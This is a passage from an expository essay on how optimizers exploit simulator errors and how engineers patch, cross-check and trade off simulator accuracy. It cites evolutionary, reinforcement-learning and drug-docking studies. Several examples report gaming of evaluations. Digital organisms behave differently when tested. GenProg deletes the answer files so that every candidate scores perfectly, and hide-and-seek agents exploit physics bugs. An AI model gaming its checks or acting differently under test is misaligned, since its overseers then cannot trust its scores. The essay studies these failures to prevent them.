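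More testing would have reduced this advantage without ending it. Ten independent tests would catch 99.9% of organisms that perform a task half the time. But an organism that performs it 5% of the time would still have about a 60% chance of passing all ten.

Ofria's successful patch tracked replication rates along each line of descent during the experiment and deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. He no longer had to predict replication rates from a separate test, so organisms gained nothing by behaving differently in it.

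### Repairs that worked

Randomizing the inputs was enough to stop the exploit in another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored most of their sensory input and alternated between eating and not eating. Once the order was randomized, a network that alternated was right only about half the time, so one that learned scored better. Ofria's organisms, by contrast, still gained from passing a randomized test half the time.

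A single repair also worked in NERO, a video game released in 2005 in which players train robots that evolve during play. Players put up walls so that the robots would learn to go around them. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the developers closed this loophole, the robots walked around the walls. The repair probably worked partly because the intended behavior was easy to evolve.

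GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. When the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the scoring program gave every candidate full marks. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the scoring or forbidding certain actions eventually led to working repairs.

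### Exploits that took a long search to find

Some exploits appear only after a lot of searching. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, a simple algorithm that randomly changes a network and averages the best variants. Each generation tested 798 variants of a network with 1.7 million weights.

In Q*bert, a player hops between platforms while avoiding enemies. One evolved player repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to gain another. Lehman and colleagues instead describe a known bug that kept the game from counting the lost life. If the first account is right, the player exploited the game's objective while following its rules, so debugging would not remove the exploit.

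Another player found the unknown bug that produced scores near a million. After finishing the first level, it jumped around apparently at random while the platforms blinked and its score rose. A shorter search could easily have missed the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained this player's network three times, and after the equivalent of one hour on 800 processors, no run averaged more than 8,000 points. After five hours, one averaged about 263,000 and the other two were below 17,000. Even the best network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in how long the player waited at the start.

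Nobody patched the error for the study, because the aim was to score well in the game as it existed. The case is still evidence that a large error can go undiscovered through years of ordinary use.

An exploit also appeared late in a hide-and-seek game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams against each other by reinforcement learning. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. This took roughly 130 million games. The researchers expected nothing further, but about 250 million games later, seekers began surfing on boxes.

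Baker and colleagues did not remove the rule that let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders instead learned a countermeasure, locking every box before building a shelter. This worked only partly. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes, and the hiders' average reward kept falling.

Baker and colleagues did penalize agents for leaving the play area. An agent lost 10 points for going too far outside an 18-meter square, while hiders earned 1 point per step for staying hidden. Packt Hub reports that without this penalty, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly.

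This removed the incentive to run away, but it did not fix the physics. Hiders also used contact errors to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle could launch them upward, as Tech Monitor also describes. Baker and colleagues leave preventing such exploits to future work. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, called the simulator high-fidelity but wrote that agents quite often exploit the environment or physics engine in unintended ways.

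### What the stories leave out

These histories are a biased sample. Engineers who patch a simulator and see nothing strange afterward have little reason to write about it, so published anecdotes make exploits look more persistent than they are. Unnoticed exploits also go unreported, which has the opposite effect of overstating how well patches work. We don't know which bias is larger.

Failing to find new exploits is also weak evidence that a simulator has none left. If 10 independent searches after a patch find none, each new search could still have up to a 26% chance of finding one, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 clean searches, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Both figures assume that the engineers would recognize any exploit a search turned up.

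### Patching as a game

Mathematical theory can help explain when repeated correction should work. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, treat it as a game between two players. The simulator is a model learned from data, such as a neural network. One player looks for a policy that the model scores badly wrong, and the other adjusts the model to reduce the largest such error. The goal is

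min over models M̂ of max over policies π of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

where V_π(M) is the policy's real score and V_π(M̂) is its simulated score. The absolute value means that the game corrects underestimates as well as overestimates. Ordinary training instead reduces the average prediction error.

Their main result about repeated correction uses a quantity called regret. In each of T rounds, the adversary chooses a policy and the model receives a loss for predicting badly under that policy. Regret is the model player's total loss minus the loss of the single model that would have done best over all the rounds. Dann and colleagues prove that

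average gap ≤ γR/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × √( ½ × (A + Regret/T) )

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the highest reward in one step, and A is the best single model's average loss per round. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, then Regret/T shrinks toward zero, and the upper bound on the average gap between real and simulated scores falls toward a level that depends on A.

As stated, A includes randomness in the real system that no model could predict. The proof also allows a tighter version that excludes this randomness, in which A is zero if one of the available models is exactly right.

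Progress can still be slow. For the robot in the earlier example, with γ = 0.99 and a perfect score of 100, the factor in front of the square root is 990. To guarantee an average gap of at most 10 points, A + Regret/T must be below about 0.0002. If A is zero and regret grows with the square root of T, halving the guaranteed gap takes 16 times as many rounds. Dann and colleagues argue that a loss more closely related to the gap could reduce the factor of 16 to four.

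The guarantee covers only the policies that the adversary actually chose. It doesn't limit the overestimate for an exploit that the adversary never tried.

### Searching for the model's errors

To find bad policies, Dann and colleagues turn the search into another reinforcement learning problem, which they call the Error-MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task.) The states, actions and physics are those of the real system, but the reward at each step is the size of the model's prediction error. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the predicted outcomes to match the real ones. A policy earns a high total reward by repeatedly reaching situations that the model predicts badly. They prove that

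largest gap ≤ γ × L × V*

where V* is the highest discounted total error that any policy can accumulate, and L limits how quickly a policy's simulated score changes with the robot's state.

This bound is tighter than the one Lei and colleagues derived from the simulator's worst one-step error. In the earlier example, their bound was about 20 points because it assumed the worst error at every step. If no policy can encounter that error more than once in ten steps, and the simulator is accurate elsewhere, the new bound is about 2 points.

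Dann and colleagues call the result a duality, but they prove an upper bound rather than an equivalence, so the policy that accumulates the most error need not be the worst exploit. For example, a robot thrashing on the ground after a fall may be very hard to predict even though its score no longer depends on how it moves. In practice, they therefore add the original task's reward to the error reward, which keeps the search closer to competent behavior.

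The method was tested on five simulated control tasks. The initial training data deliberately contained few examples from regions where forces change abruptly, such as ground contacts and joint limits. In those regions, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

| Task | Average error: standard | Average error: game | Sensitive regions: standard | Sensitive regions: game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
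| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

This comparison favors the game-based method, which could collect new data where its errors were large, while the standard model learned only from the initial data. Some of the improvement might have come from having more data in the sensitive regions, however that data was collected.

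A separate experiment by Dann and colleagues provides better evidence about exploits. Two methods each learned a simulator from a million steps in the target environment. New policies were then trained entirely inside the learned simulators, with nothing to discourage them from exploiting errors. Policies trained in the game's simulator performed close to the best possible level in all four tasks, while those trained in the standard simulator failed in three. But the target environments were also physics simulations. If one of them had a fault in how it simulated contact, a learned model that copied the fault would have counted as accurate.

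### What convergence requires

Dann and colleagues also prove that a version of the game converges: the players' average choices approach a point where neither could do much better by changing. Convergence doesn't guarantee that the model's errors disappear. They can disappear only if some available model can represent the real system, the adversary finds the exploits, and the model receives real data about each one.

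When no available model is exactly right, reducing one error may increase another. In the pendulum task, the error in sensitive regions fell by more than half, but the average error rose by 38%. Dann and colleagues attribute this to the model using its limited capacity where accuracy matters most. The carbon model may have had a similar limitation, since preventing superposition did not make its energies correct for other strange arrangements. The NERO developers had an easier task because they could decide exactly what a wall should do.

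Real data about an exploit can be hard to get. If one in 10,000 training examples involves a faulty contact, but an exploiting policy spends a tenth of its time in such contacts, and the model is accurate everywhere else, then the model's average error is 1,000 times larger under that policy than on the training data. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes engineers can collect new data from the real system during training. Ofria could do this by observing how fast organisms actually replicated. The physicists couldn't measure the energy of carbon atoms piled at one point. They could use theory to reject that arrangement, but this didn't give them the right energy for every arrangement the search might try next.

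It can be hard to find every exploit. Only one of three training runs found the scoring bug in Q*bert, and agents playing hide-and-seek took hundreds of millions of games to discover box surfing. The theory requires an adversary that finds the worst policy, but in practice the adversary is another learning algorithm, which can miss rare exploits. Engineers who patch only the exploits found in short searches may therefore see new ones when they run a longer search.

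### Which patches last

The most durable patches remove what makes a whole family of exploits work. Ofria's lineage tracking did this by measuring actual replication, and Sims's better integration method did it for creatures that gained energy by twitching. A sorting test can do it by requiring the output to contain exactly the input numbers in the right order, provided it uses enough different lists.

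An engineer could also compare the energy a simulated creature gains with the work its muscles do, and reject any creature that gains more than its muscles put in. This check would catch both twitching swimmers and vibrating robots, even if nobody knew where the extra energy came from. It would not catch creatures that exploit a floor with too much grip, because the grip can improve a score without adding energy.

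Banning superposed atoms ruled out only one kind of impossible arrangement. The penalty in hide-and-seek was broader because it removed the advantage of leaving the play area by any route, but it did not address exploits inside it. Fixing the bug in NERO's engine that let robots climb walls left any other bugs in place.

Patches can also create new loopholes. In one GenProg project, researchers limited each program's processor time to prevent runaway calculations. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time. Krcah's second way of scoring jumpers similarly replaced one loophole with another.

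Correcting a learned model too strongly can make it less reliable. Dann and colleagues tried two limits on how heavily the hopper's model could weight newly found errors. The error in sensitive regions was 0.077 with a maximum weight of 3 and 0.119 with a maximum of 10, and the results varied more between runs at the higher limit.

A patch may also forbid legitimate designs, as Cheney's larger minimum body size could have done. Lehman and colleagues describe a valid solution that looked impossible. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects one of several input signals and passes it on. The solution seemed to have too few rules to work, so Hodjat's team suspected a scoring bug. They tested it on every possible input, and it was always correct, because it relied on the order in which the system applied the rules. Raising the minimum number of rules would have excluded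 this correct solution. A robot has far too many possible situations to test them all, so its designers may have to build a suspicious design to find out whether it works.

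## Whether several simulators catch what one misses

A second simulator can expose an error that nobody has thought to look for. If a robot walks 30 meters in one simulator and falls over in another, at least one simulator is wrong, and the engineer learns this without building the robot. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), a paper on testing self-driving cars, cites researchers who ran the same tests of a pedestrian detector in two driving simulators and got inconsistent safety violations.

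Agreement among simulators is harder to interpret, because they may share an error. It is also weaker evidence if the optimizer has already used all their scores.

### Averaging, requiring and holding back

One option is to train on the average score from several simulators. As with randomization, an exploit that works in only one simulator still wins if it scores high enough there. If a gait that uses no exploit covers 10 meters in each of three simulators, while an exploit covers 40 meters in one and 2 in each of the others, the exploit wins with an average of 14.7 meters.

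A stricter rule is to rank gaits by their lowest score across the three simulators, so that an exploit has to score well in all of them. Under this rule, the exploit gets 2 and the honest gait gets 10. However, one faulty simulator can then rule out a good design. Singh, for example, found that a policy able to walk in a physics engine often fell in a learned simulator that predicted that engine accurately.

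An engineer can also reserve one simulator for testing the finished design. Because the optimizer never receives this simulator's scores, it can't select designs for exploiting the simulator's particular errors. A large drop in score suggests that the design exploits errors in the simulators used for optimization. The test can detect this problem, but the engineer still has to find a better design.

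### The arithmetic of shared errors

None of these methods detects an error that all the simulators share. Suppose a trick has a 1% chance of working in any one simulator. If the chances are independent, it works in all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. Now suppose half of the tricks that work in any one simulator do so because of an assumption common to all three, such as rigid legs. Then about 0.5% of all tricks, or one in 200, work in all three, which is 5,000 times as many as if the chances were independent. Adding more simulators with the same assumption would not catch these tricks.

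By the time engineers cross-check a design, the optimizer may already have found an exploit that scores well in the first simulator. That exploit has a one in 10,000 chance of passing the other two simulators if their errors are independent, but about a one in two chance if they share the assumption.

Averaging several simulators also reduces small errors less when the simulators share some of those errors. In the earlier example of a search over 1,000 designs, one simulator with normal errors of standard deviation 1 overestimated the winner by 2.29 on average. Averaging three simulators with independent errors reduces this to 0.94. If half of the error variance is common to all three, the overestimate is 1.67, and adding more such simulators never brings it below 1.32.

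### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers have tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In N-version programming, several people each write a program for the same task without consulting one another, and the computer uses the output that most of the programs produce. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran the 27 programs on a million random tests.

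The programs were very reliable individually. Of the 27, six never failed, and 23, including those six, gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, and on two of those tests eight failed. The total is about ten times the 126 or so shared failures expected if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults. They suggest that testing may catch most faults that occur in only one program, leaving those that come from shared misconceptions.

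Comparing the programs would still have exposed most failures. In about 92% of the tests where any program failed, only one did, although a single unreliable program failed in more than half of them. But these tests were random, and an optimizer that had to get past every program would search for cases where they all fail.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs, and theirs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, so we can't take a figure for physics engines from their experiment. Engineers also can't easily establish that shared errors are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one trick in a million passes all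 three simulators, an engineer would need to test about three million random tricks and find that none pass.

### Evolving in four engines at once

In *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, Boeing and Bräunl (2012) proposed running each candidate in several simulators during the search and using the differences between them as a range of variation that a controller must tolerate. Boeing (2009) introduced the method in his doctoral thesis, *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer*, and described it as a modification of high-fidelity simulation that borrows some ideas from Jakobi's minimal simulations. Because the variation comes from disagreements between the engines, a controller can still rely on the physics where they agree.

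Using several engines partly answers the objection that designers don't know what to randomize, because the simulated behavior varies wherever the engines disagree. But a feature that every engine gets wrong in the same way doesn't vary. Boeing assumes that each engine's behavior matches reality more often than not.

Boeing tested 13 engines on friction, bouncing, collisions and other basics, and found none adequate in every respect. In the main experiment, an evolutionary algorithm developed gaits for Andy 2, a two-legged robot about 35 centimeters tall, in four engines. Some engines gave consistently higher scores than others, so Boeing rescaled each engine's scores before adding them up. A candidate that broke a basic rule in any engine, for instance by falling over, scored zero and skipped the remaining engines. This saved time, so using two engines took 1.8 times as long as using one.

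Every gait that Boeing evolved using several simulators walked on the real robot, while some gaits evolved in a single simulator did not. In a separate experiment with an underwater vehicle, controllers evolved with two models of water performed better than those evolved with either model alone. These results support checking candidates in more than one simulator during the search.

Disagreement between engines can also be hard to interpret. Around generation 350 of one run, the best gait's scores improved in three engines and got worse in the fourth. The fourth engine might have been wrong, or the other three might have shared an assumption, such as a method of detecting collisions, that the new gait exploited. In the second case, siding with the majority would have favored the exploit. Boeing notes that only tests on the robot could settle which engine was closest to reality.

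Boeing's software also translated one description of the robot for every engine. This saves a lot of work, but if the description contains the wrong mass or a poor model of the motors, every engine has the same error.

### Kicks that had to pass a second simulator

In *Bridging the Reality Gap*, Eaton (2016) used a second simulator only after the search, to test the results. An evolutionary algorithm first developed kicks for the Nao, a humanoid robot, in the V-REP simulator. Eaton then tested ten high-scoring kicks from one run on the robot itself and in Webots, a simulator with a different physics engine.

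| Result in Webots | Number of kicks | Stable on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 |
| Unstable at times | 3 | 0 |
| Consistently unstable | 2 | 0 |

If Eaton had selected only the kicks that passed in Webots, four in five would have been stable on the real robot, instead of four in ten. The sample is tiny, and Eaton ran the real robot more slowly than the simulated one to protect it. One kick that passed in both simulators still failed in reality. Another worked but left the robot briefly unsteady at the end. Eaton suspects that the friction values in both simulators differed from those of the real floor, an error that comparing the simulators would not reveal.

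A simpler simulator can help check a model trained in a more detailed one. In *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles*, Buitenweg found that training driving models in CARLA, a detailed simulator, and testing them in the simpler Duckietown simulator gave a rough estimate of the gap between simulation and reality. Training in Duckietown and testing in CARLA worked much less well. Buitenweg concludes that even the better arrangement is not reliable enough to replace real tests.

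### Three simulators for a humanoid

Lei and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning with PolySim, a system that trains one policy in several simulators at the same time. They used Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis to teach a humanoid to imitate 14 recorded human movements, then tested the policies in MuJoCo, which they had not used in training. An attempt failed if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a meter.

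| Training simulators | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| Isaac Sim | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 10.0% |
| All three | 56.4% |

Lei and colleagues highlight a 52.8% gain, which is the percentage-point difference between using all three simulators and using Isaac Sim alone. Compared with Isaac Gym alone, the gain is only 6.4 points. Without testing in MuJoCo, an engineer who started with either simulator could not have known how large the gain would be.

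Training in the simulators one after another did not work nearly as well. It raised success in unseen simulators only slightly in two cases and lowered it in the other two. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the policy forgetting what it learned in the earlier simulators.

The two Isaac simulators also share a physics engine, PhysX. *Isaac Gym* (2021) describes an interface to PhysX, the engine behind RoboTwin's flying can. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes Isaac Lab, a training framework built on Isaac Sim and its physics engine, which *GPUSimBench* (2026) identifies as PhysX. A fault in the PhysX code they share could therefore affect both simulators.

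Two simulators that share an engine aren't interchangeable. Policies trained in Isaac Gym succeeded in 32% of attempts in Isaac Sim, which uses the same engine, and in 50% of attempts in MuJoCo, which uses a different one. Policies trained in Isaac Sim succeeded in 14% of attempts in Isaac Gym. Truong and colleagues also found poor transfer between two simulators built on Bullet. The versions, settings and motor models around an engine can matter as much as the engine, so engineers can't tell from the engines' names how independent two simulators are.

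For one difficult movement, which Lei and colleagues call Kobe, a policy trained in both Isaac simulators succeeded in 10% of attempts in MuJoCo. Adding Genesis to the training raised this to 100%, which looks like strong evidence for adding a different engine. However, the policy trained only in the two Isaac simulators had also succeeded in 100% of attempts in Genesis, so an engineer who had held Genesis back as the final test would have approved a policy that failed in 90% of attempts in MuJoCo.

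Lei and colleagues report that policies trained in various combinations of simulators, with domain randomization, all worked on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They give no success rates or tracking errors for these trials and no comparison with a policy trained in one simulator. The trials therefore show that the method can produce a working policy, but not that it reduces the overestimate.

### What the PolySim theorem assumes

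Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that mixing simulators reduces the gap to reality. It builds on their earlier bound, which depends on the simulator's worst one-step error. In the mixture, each step follows the physics of simulator i with probability w_i, the weight of that simulator. The theorem states that

largest gap for the mixture ≤ smallest, over the simulators, of the largest gap for each one

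where "largest gap" means the biggest difference between simulated and real scores for any policy. As written, it appears to cover every choice of weights. The proof covers only the best choice, and it assumes that this mixture is closer to reality than any single simulator. The assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

They illustrate it with a diagram in which reality lies among several simulators and a mixture lies closer to it than any of them. Under their measure of error, opposite errors don't cancel, although the diagram suggests they do. Suppose one simulator moves a foot 2 millimeters too far and another moves it 2 millimeters too little. A half-and-half mixture is still wrong by 2 millimeters at every step, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other.

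If the real system has no randomness, the mixture's error in each situation is the weighted average of the simulators' errors there. Mixing can reduce the worst error only if the simulators do badly in different situations. In the table below, simulator A handles sliding well and landing badly, B does the reverse, and C is poor at both.

| Simulator | Error when a foot slides (mm) | Error when a foot lands (mm) | Worst error (mm) |
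|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A and B, equal weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B and C, equal weights | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The mixture of A and B is better than either alone. Adding C at equal weight makes the mixture worse than A or B alone, so mixing doesn't help with every choice of weights. And if A and B were both wrong by 5 millimeters when a foot lands, no mixture of the two could reduce the worst error. To choose good weights, engineers would have to measure the real robot and find where each simulator goes wrong.

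The proof is also weak because it compares upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. Lei and colleagues deal with this by assuming that some policy comes close to the bound for the best single simulator, which may not be true of a real robot. The theorem also describes switching between simulators from step to step, whereas PolySim runs each simulated robot in one simulator. The experiments in MuJoCo are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

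### A second model that is no more detailed

Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, showed that controllers can transfer poorly even without the added complexity of reality, which engineers often blame for the problem. They designed controllers for robot swarms in one simulation model, A, and tested them in another, B, which they call a pseudo-reality. The two models ran in the same simulator and differed only in noise. B had three times as much noise in the wheels and 18 times as much in the light sensors, and it lost slightly more messages between robots.

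Scores dropped in B, and some rankings reversed. In A, EvoStick, which evolves neural networks, had produced better swarms than Vanilla, which combines ready-made behaviors such as moving toward a light. In B, Vanilla's swarms were better, as they had been on real robots. Ligot and Birattari had chosen B by trial and error to reproduce this reversal. In a follow-up, *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, they instead drew models at random from a range around A and got similar results.

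They conclude that the design method overfits, adapting to details of the model it searches in. A model that matched reality exactly would cause no drop, so this finding doesn't count against accuracy. But it suggests that adding detail to a simulator won't help much unless the detail also brings its predictions closer to reality.

It also suggests a cheap test, which Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, compared with real results. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 45 tasks, all designed in model A and then run on real swarms. For each controller, they predicted the real score using A, B or a random model from the range around A. They measured the error as

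error = ((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

so an error of 1 means that the prediction was off by as much as the real score itself.

| Model used for prediction | Median error | Pairs ranked correctly | Pairs from the same kind of method | Pairs from different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (used for design) | 1.0 | 47% | 45% | 51% |
| B | 0.26 | 54% | 46% | 67% |
| Random model | 0.41 | 51% | 45% | 60% |

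B was much better than A at predicting scores, but only slightly better at predicting which of two controllers would do better on real robots. Most of its advantage came from comparing different kinds of method, such as evolved neural networks with combinations of ready-made behaviors. Between two controllers of the same kind, no model did better than chance. A held-out simulator of this sort can show that a method overfits, but it's a poor way to choose the best design the method produces.

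Score predictions also improved most where overfitting was worst. For evolved neural networks, the median error fell from almost 26 in model A, which corresponds to a predicted score about six times the real one, to 1 in model B. For controllers that combined ready-made behaviors, the median error was about 0.1 in both models.

Taking the median prediction of 50 random models reduced the error from 0.41 to about 0.30, but using 500 reduced it no further. Shared errors would explain this, and the models all used the same simulator with different noise settings.

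### When the held-out simulator joins the search

B predicted real scores better than A, which might be a reason to design the controllers in B. Ligot and Birattari did so with EvoStick and with Chocolate, an improved version of Vanilla. They designed 80 controllers in total for two tasks and ran each one on 20 real robots.

| Method | Loss of score in reality, designed in A | Loss of score in reality, designed in B |
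|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 29% | 25% |
| EvoStick | 81% | 86% |

Designing in B produced no better performance on the real robots, and the losses were about the same. B had been a good predictor partly because the optimizer had not been searching in it. Once the optimizer searched in B, the controllers overfitted to B instead of A. This is some of the most direct evidence that exploits can move, although the controllers may have adapted to B in many small ways rather than through one identifiable trick.

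An engineer can cause the same problem without putting the held-out simulator into the score, by repeating the search until a design passes the held-out test. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 designs the search returns are exploits, that each exploit has a 1% chance of passing, and that the one genuine design always passes. About ten exploits then pass for every genuine design, so the engineer will end up with an exploit about 91% of the time. If nine designs in ten are exploits instead, the figure is about 8%. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence that a design is genuine after hundreds of failures than after one or two.

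Researchers can also overfit to a held-out model over many projects. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*, for example, uses a second noise model in place of real robots to judge new design methods. If researchers keep only the methods that do well in one such model, they will gradually also favor methods that benefit from its errors.

Ligot and Birattari suggest using predictors like B to stop a search before it overfits, or to discard candidates that seem unlikely to transfer. Stopping early gives the search little information about B, because B only selects one moment in each run. Discarding candidates in every generation gives it much more, because the surviving designs are the ones B rates highly. An engineer who discards candidates this way needs another simulator, or the real robots, for the final test.

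## What accuracy costs in breadth of search

Finer steps, richer models and second simulators all take extra computing time. If the total time is fixed, an engineer who uses them can score fewer candidates, and a narrower search is more likely to miss the best designs. A more accurate simulator can therefore reduce exploits and still lead to a worse design.

### Why accurate evaluations cost more

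The time to simulate a trial is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, so making the steps one-tenth as long takes ten times as much computing. But some improvements, such as semi-implicit Euler, add almost no computing. A method that computes the forces four times per step does more work in each step but can often use much longer steps.

Detailed bodies take a lot of computing to simulate. If an engineer halves the width of the cells in a soft robot like Cheney's, the robot has eight times as many cells. Each cell also vibrates about twice as fast, because its mass falls more than its stiffness does, so the simulator needs time steps half as long. Each trial then takes about 16 times as much computing. Richer contact models also add computing, because they replace a single contact point with many, and the engine has to find forces that satisfy all of them together.

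Extra simulators add running time, as they did in Boeing's search. By contrast, Truong and colleagues could simulate about 23 times as many steps per day by leaving out leg physics.

Parallel hardware helps most with simulations that need little computation. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) describes a simulator for surgical robotics that runs many copies of a task on one graphics processor. Running more copies brought the largest gains in light rigid-body tasks. In most of the heavier tasks, which involved particles or surgery, simulating the physics took up most of the training time.

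*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) formalizes the problem as finding the policy that performs best in the real system while keeping the total cost of simulator queries within a budget Γ. Each query to simulator k has a cost λ_k. With a single simulator, the number of queries is Γ/λ, so an accurate simulator that costs 1,000 times as much per query allows one-thousandth as many queries.

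### A million rough scores or a thousand good ones

Suppose a fast simulator has a typical error of s = 1, and an accurate one has s = 0.25 but takes 1,000 times as long. The designs' real values again have a standard deviation of 1. The same computing time can score a million designs with the fast simulator or a thousand with the accurate one, and the selection formula gives the average result of each search.

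| | Cheap simulator | Accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Designs scored | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Winner's simulated score | 6.88 | 3.34 |
| Winner's real value | 3.44 | 3.14 |
| Overestimate | 3.44 | 0.20 |

The search with the less accurate simulator finds the better design, although it overestimates that design's performance 17 times as much. That simulator is the better choice for an engineer who only wants the best design and will measure it anyway. The accurate simulator is better if the engineer needs to know how well the winner will perform.

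The search with the less accurate simulator finds a design that is only slightly better. The selected design's true value averages M/√(1 + s²), where s is the simulator's error and M is the average highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. M grows slowly, from 3.24 for 1,000 designs to 4.86 for a million, so a thousand times as many designs raises it by only half. If the less accurate simulator's error were above about 1.18, the accurate search would find the better design. With the error at 1, the less accurate simulator has to score at least 130 times as many designs as the accurate one to find the better design.

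*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) uses a similar model to explain why drug discovery became less efficient while the tools for screening molecules became much faster. It looks at the share of selected candidates that turn out to be good. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between a test and the real outcome by 0.1 can increase that share more than testing ten or a hundred times as many candidates. If the correlation is very low, testing more candidates hardly helps.

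In the example above, the correlation between simulated and real values is 0.71 for the less accurate simulator and 0.97 for the more accurate one. Testing a thousand times as many candidates was just enough to make up for the lower correlation.

Scannell and Bosley also calculated the effect of using several imperfect tests in sequence. Each test passes candidates that score in the top tenth of the original set, and a candidate is good if it belongs to the real top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 has to screen 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 have to screen 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 have to screen 70, because each test also rejects some good candidates. Requiring a design to pass several mediocre simulators therefore increases the number of candidates to screen as well as the running time.

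### When a rare artifact fills the top ranks

The comparison reverses if the less accurate simulator has a rare, large fault. Suppose the fault adds 10 points to the score of one design in every 10,000, as in the earlier example. A search of a million designs includes about 100 of these, so it selects one with a score of about 13.5 but a real value of only 1.8. The search with the more accurate simulator still finds a design with a real value of 3.14 if that simulator lacks the fault. Even if it has the same fault, a search of 1,000 designs has only a 10% chance of including an affected design, and the design it selects has a real value of about 2.8 on average.

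In drug discovery, docking programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a protein, and researchers synthesize and test some of the molecules with the best scores. In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) docked up to 1.7 billion molecules against three proteins. As they docked more molecules, the scores of the top 5,000 improved steadily, but the best score improved faster. The molecules at the very top scored so well because of faults in the scoring rather than an unusually good fit.

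For one protein, more than 98% of the top 100 molecules had some hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. These artifacts were almost absent among molecules ranked below the top 100,000. The artifacts also differed from protein to protein and were too rare for the usual control tests to detect.

Lyu and colleagues calculate the effect of a scoring artifact that occurs in 0.001% of molecules and always puts them at the top of the ranking. If researchers can test only 100 molecules, those with the artifact take up 10 of the tests in a search of a million molecules and all 100 in a search of a billion.

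Even so, larger searches have found better molecules in laboratory tests. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a search that docked 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme with an earlier search of 99 million. In the larger search, the share of tested molecules that worked was twice as high, and the best ones were more potent. The doubling is uncertain because the researchers had tested only 44 molecules from the smaller search and found that such rates stabilize only after several hundred tests. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* also reports more potent molecules from 2.6 billion candidates than from 7 million, but that comparison is similarly uncertain because the smaller search had only 34 tests.

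### Scoring every genetic circuit

Researchers can rarely measure how much design quality they lose by using a simulator that takes little compute, because they don't know the best design it missed. Flynn (2026) avoided this problem in *Fidelity Regret* by choosing a search space small enough to score every design. The designs were genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that switch one another on and off inside a cell to compute a logical function such as AND. A designer picks three or four gates from a library that biologists have already measured. Five libraries and two layouts for each circuit size gave 21,362 combinations.

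The cheap simulator predicts each gate's average output and scores how clearly the circuit's "on" signal stands out from its "off" signal. Flynn compared it with more detailed models, called references. Two of them add the variation between individual cells, one estimates how much the circuit slows the cell's growth, and one calculates its response time. The loss from using the cheap simulator is

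fidelity regret = best reference score of any design − reference score of the cheap simulator's top design

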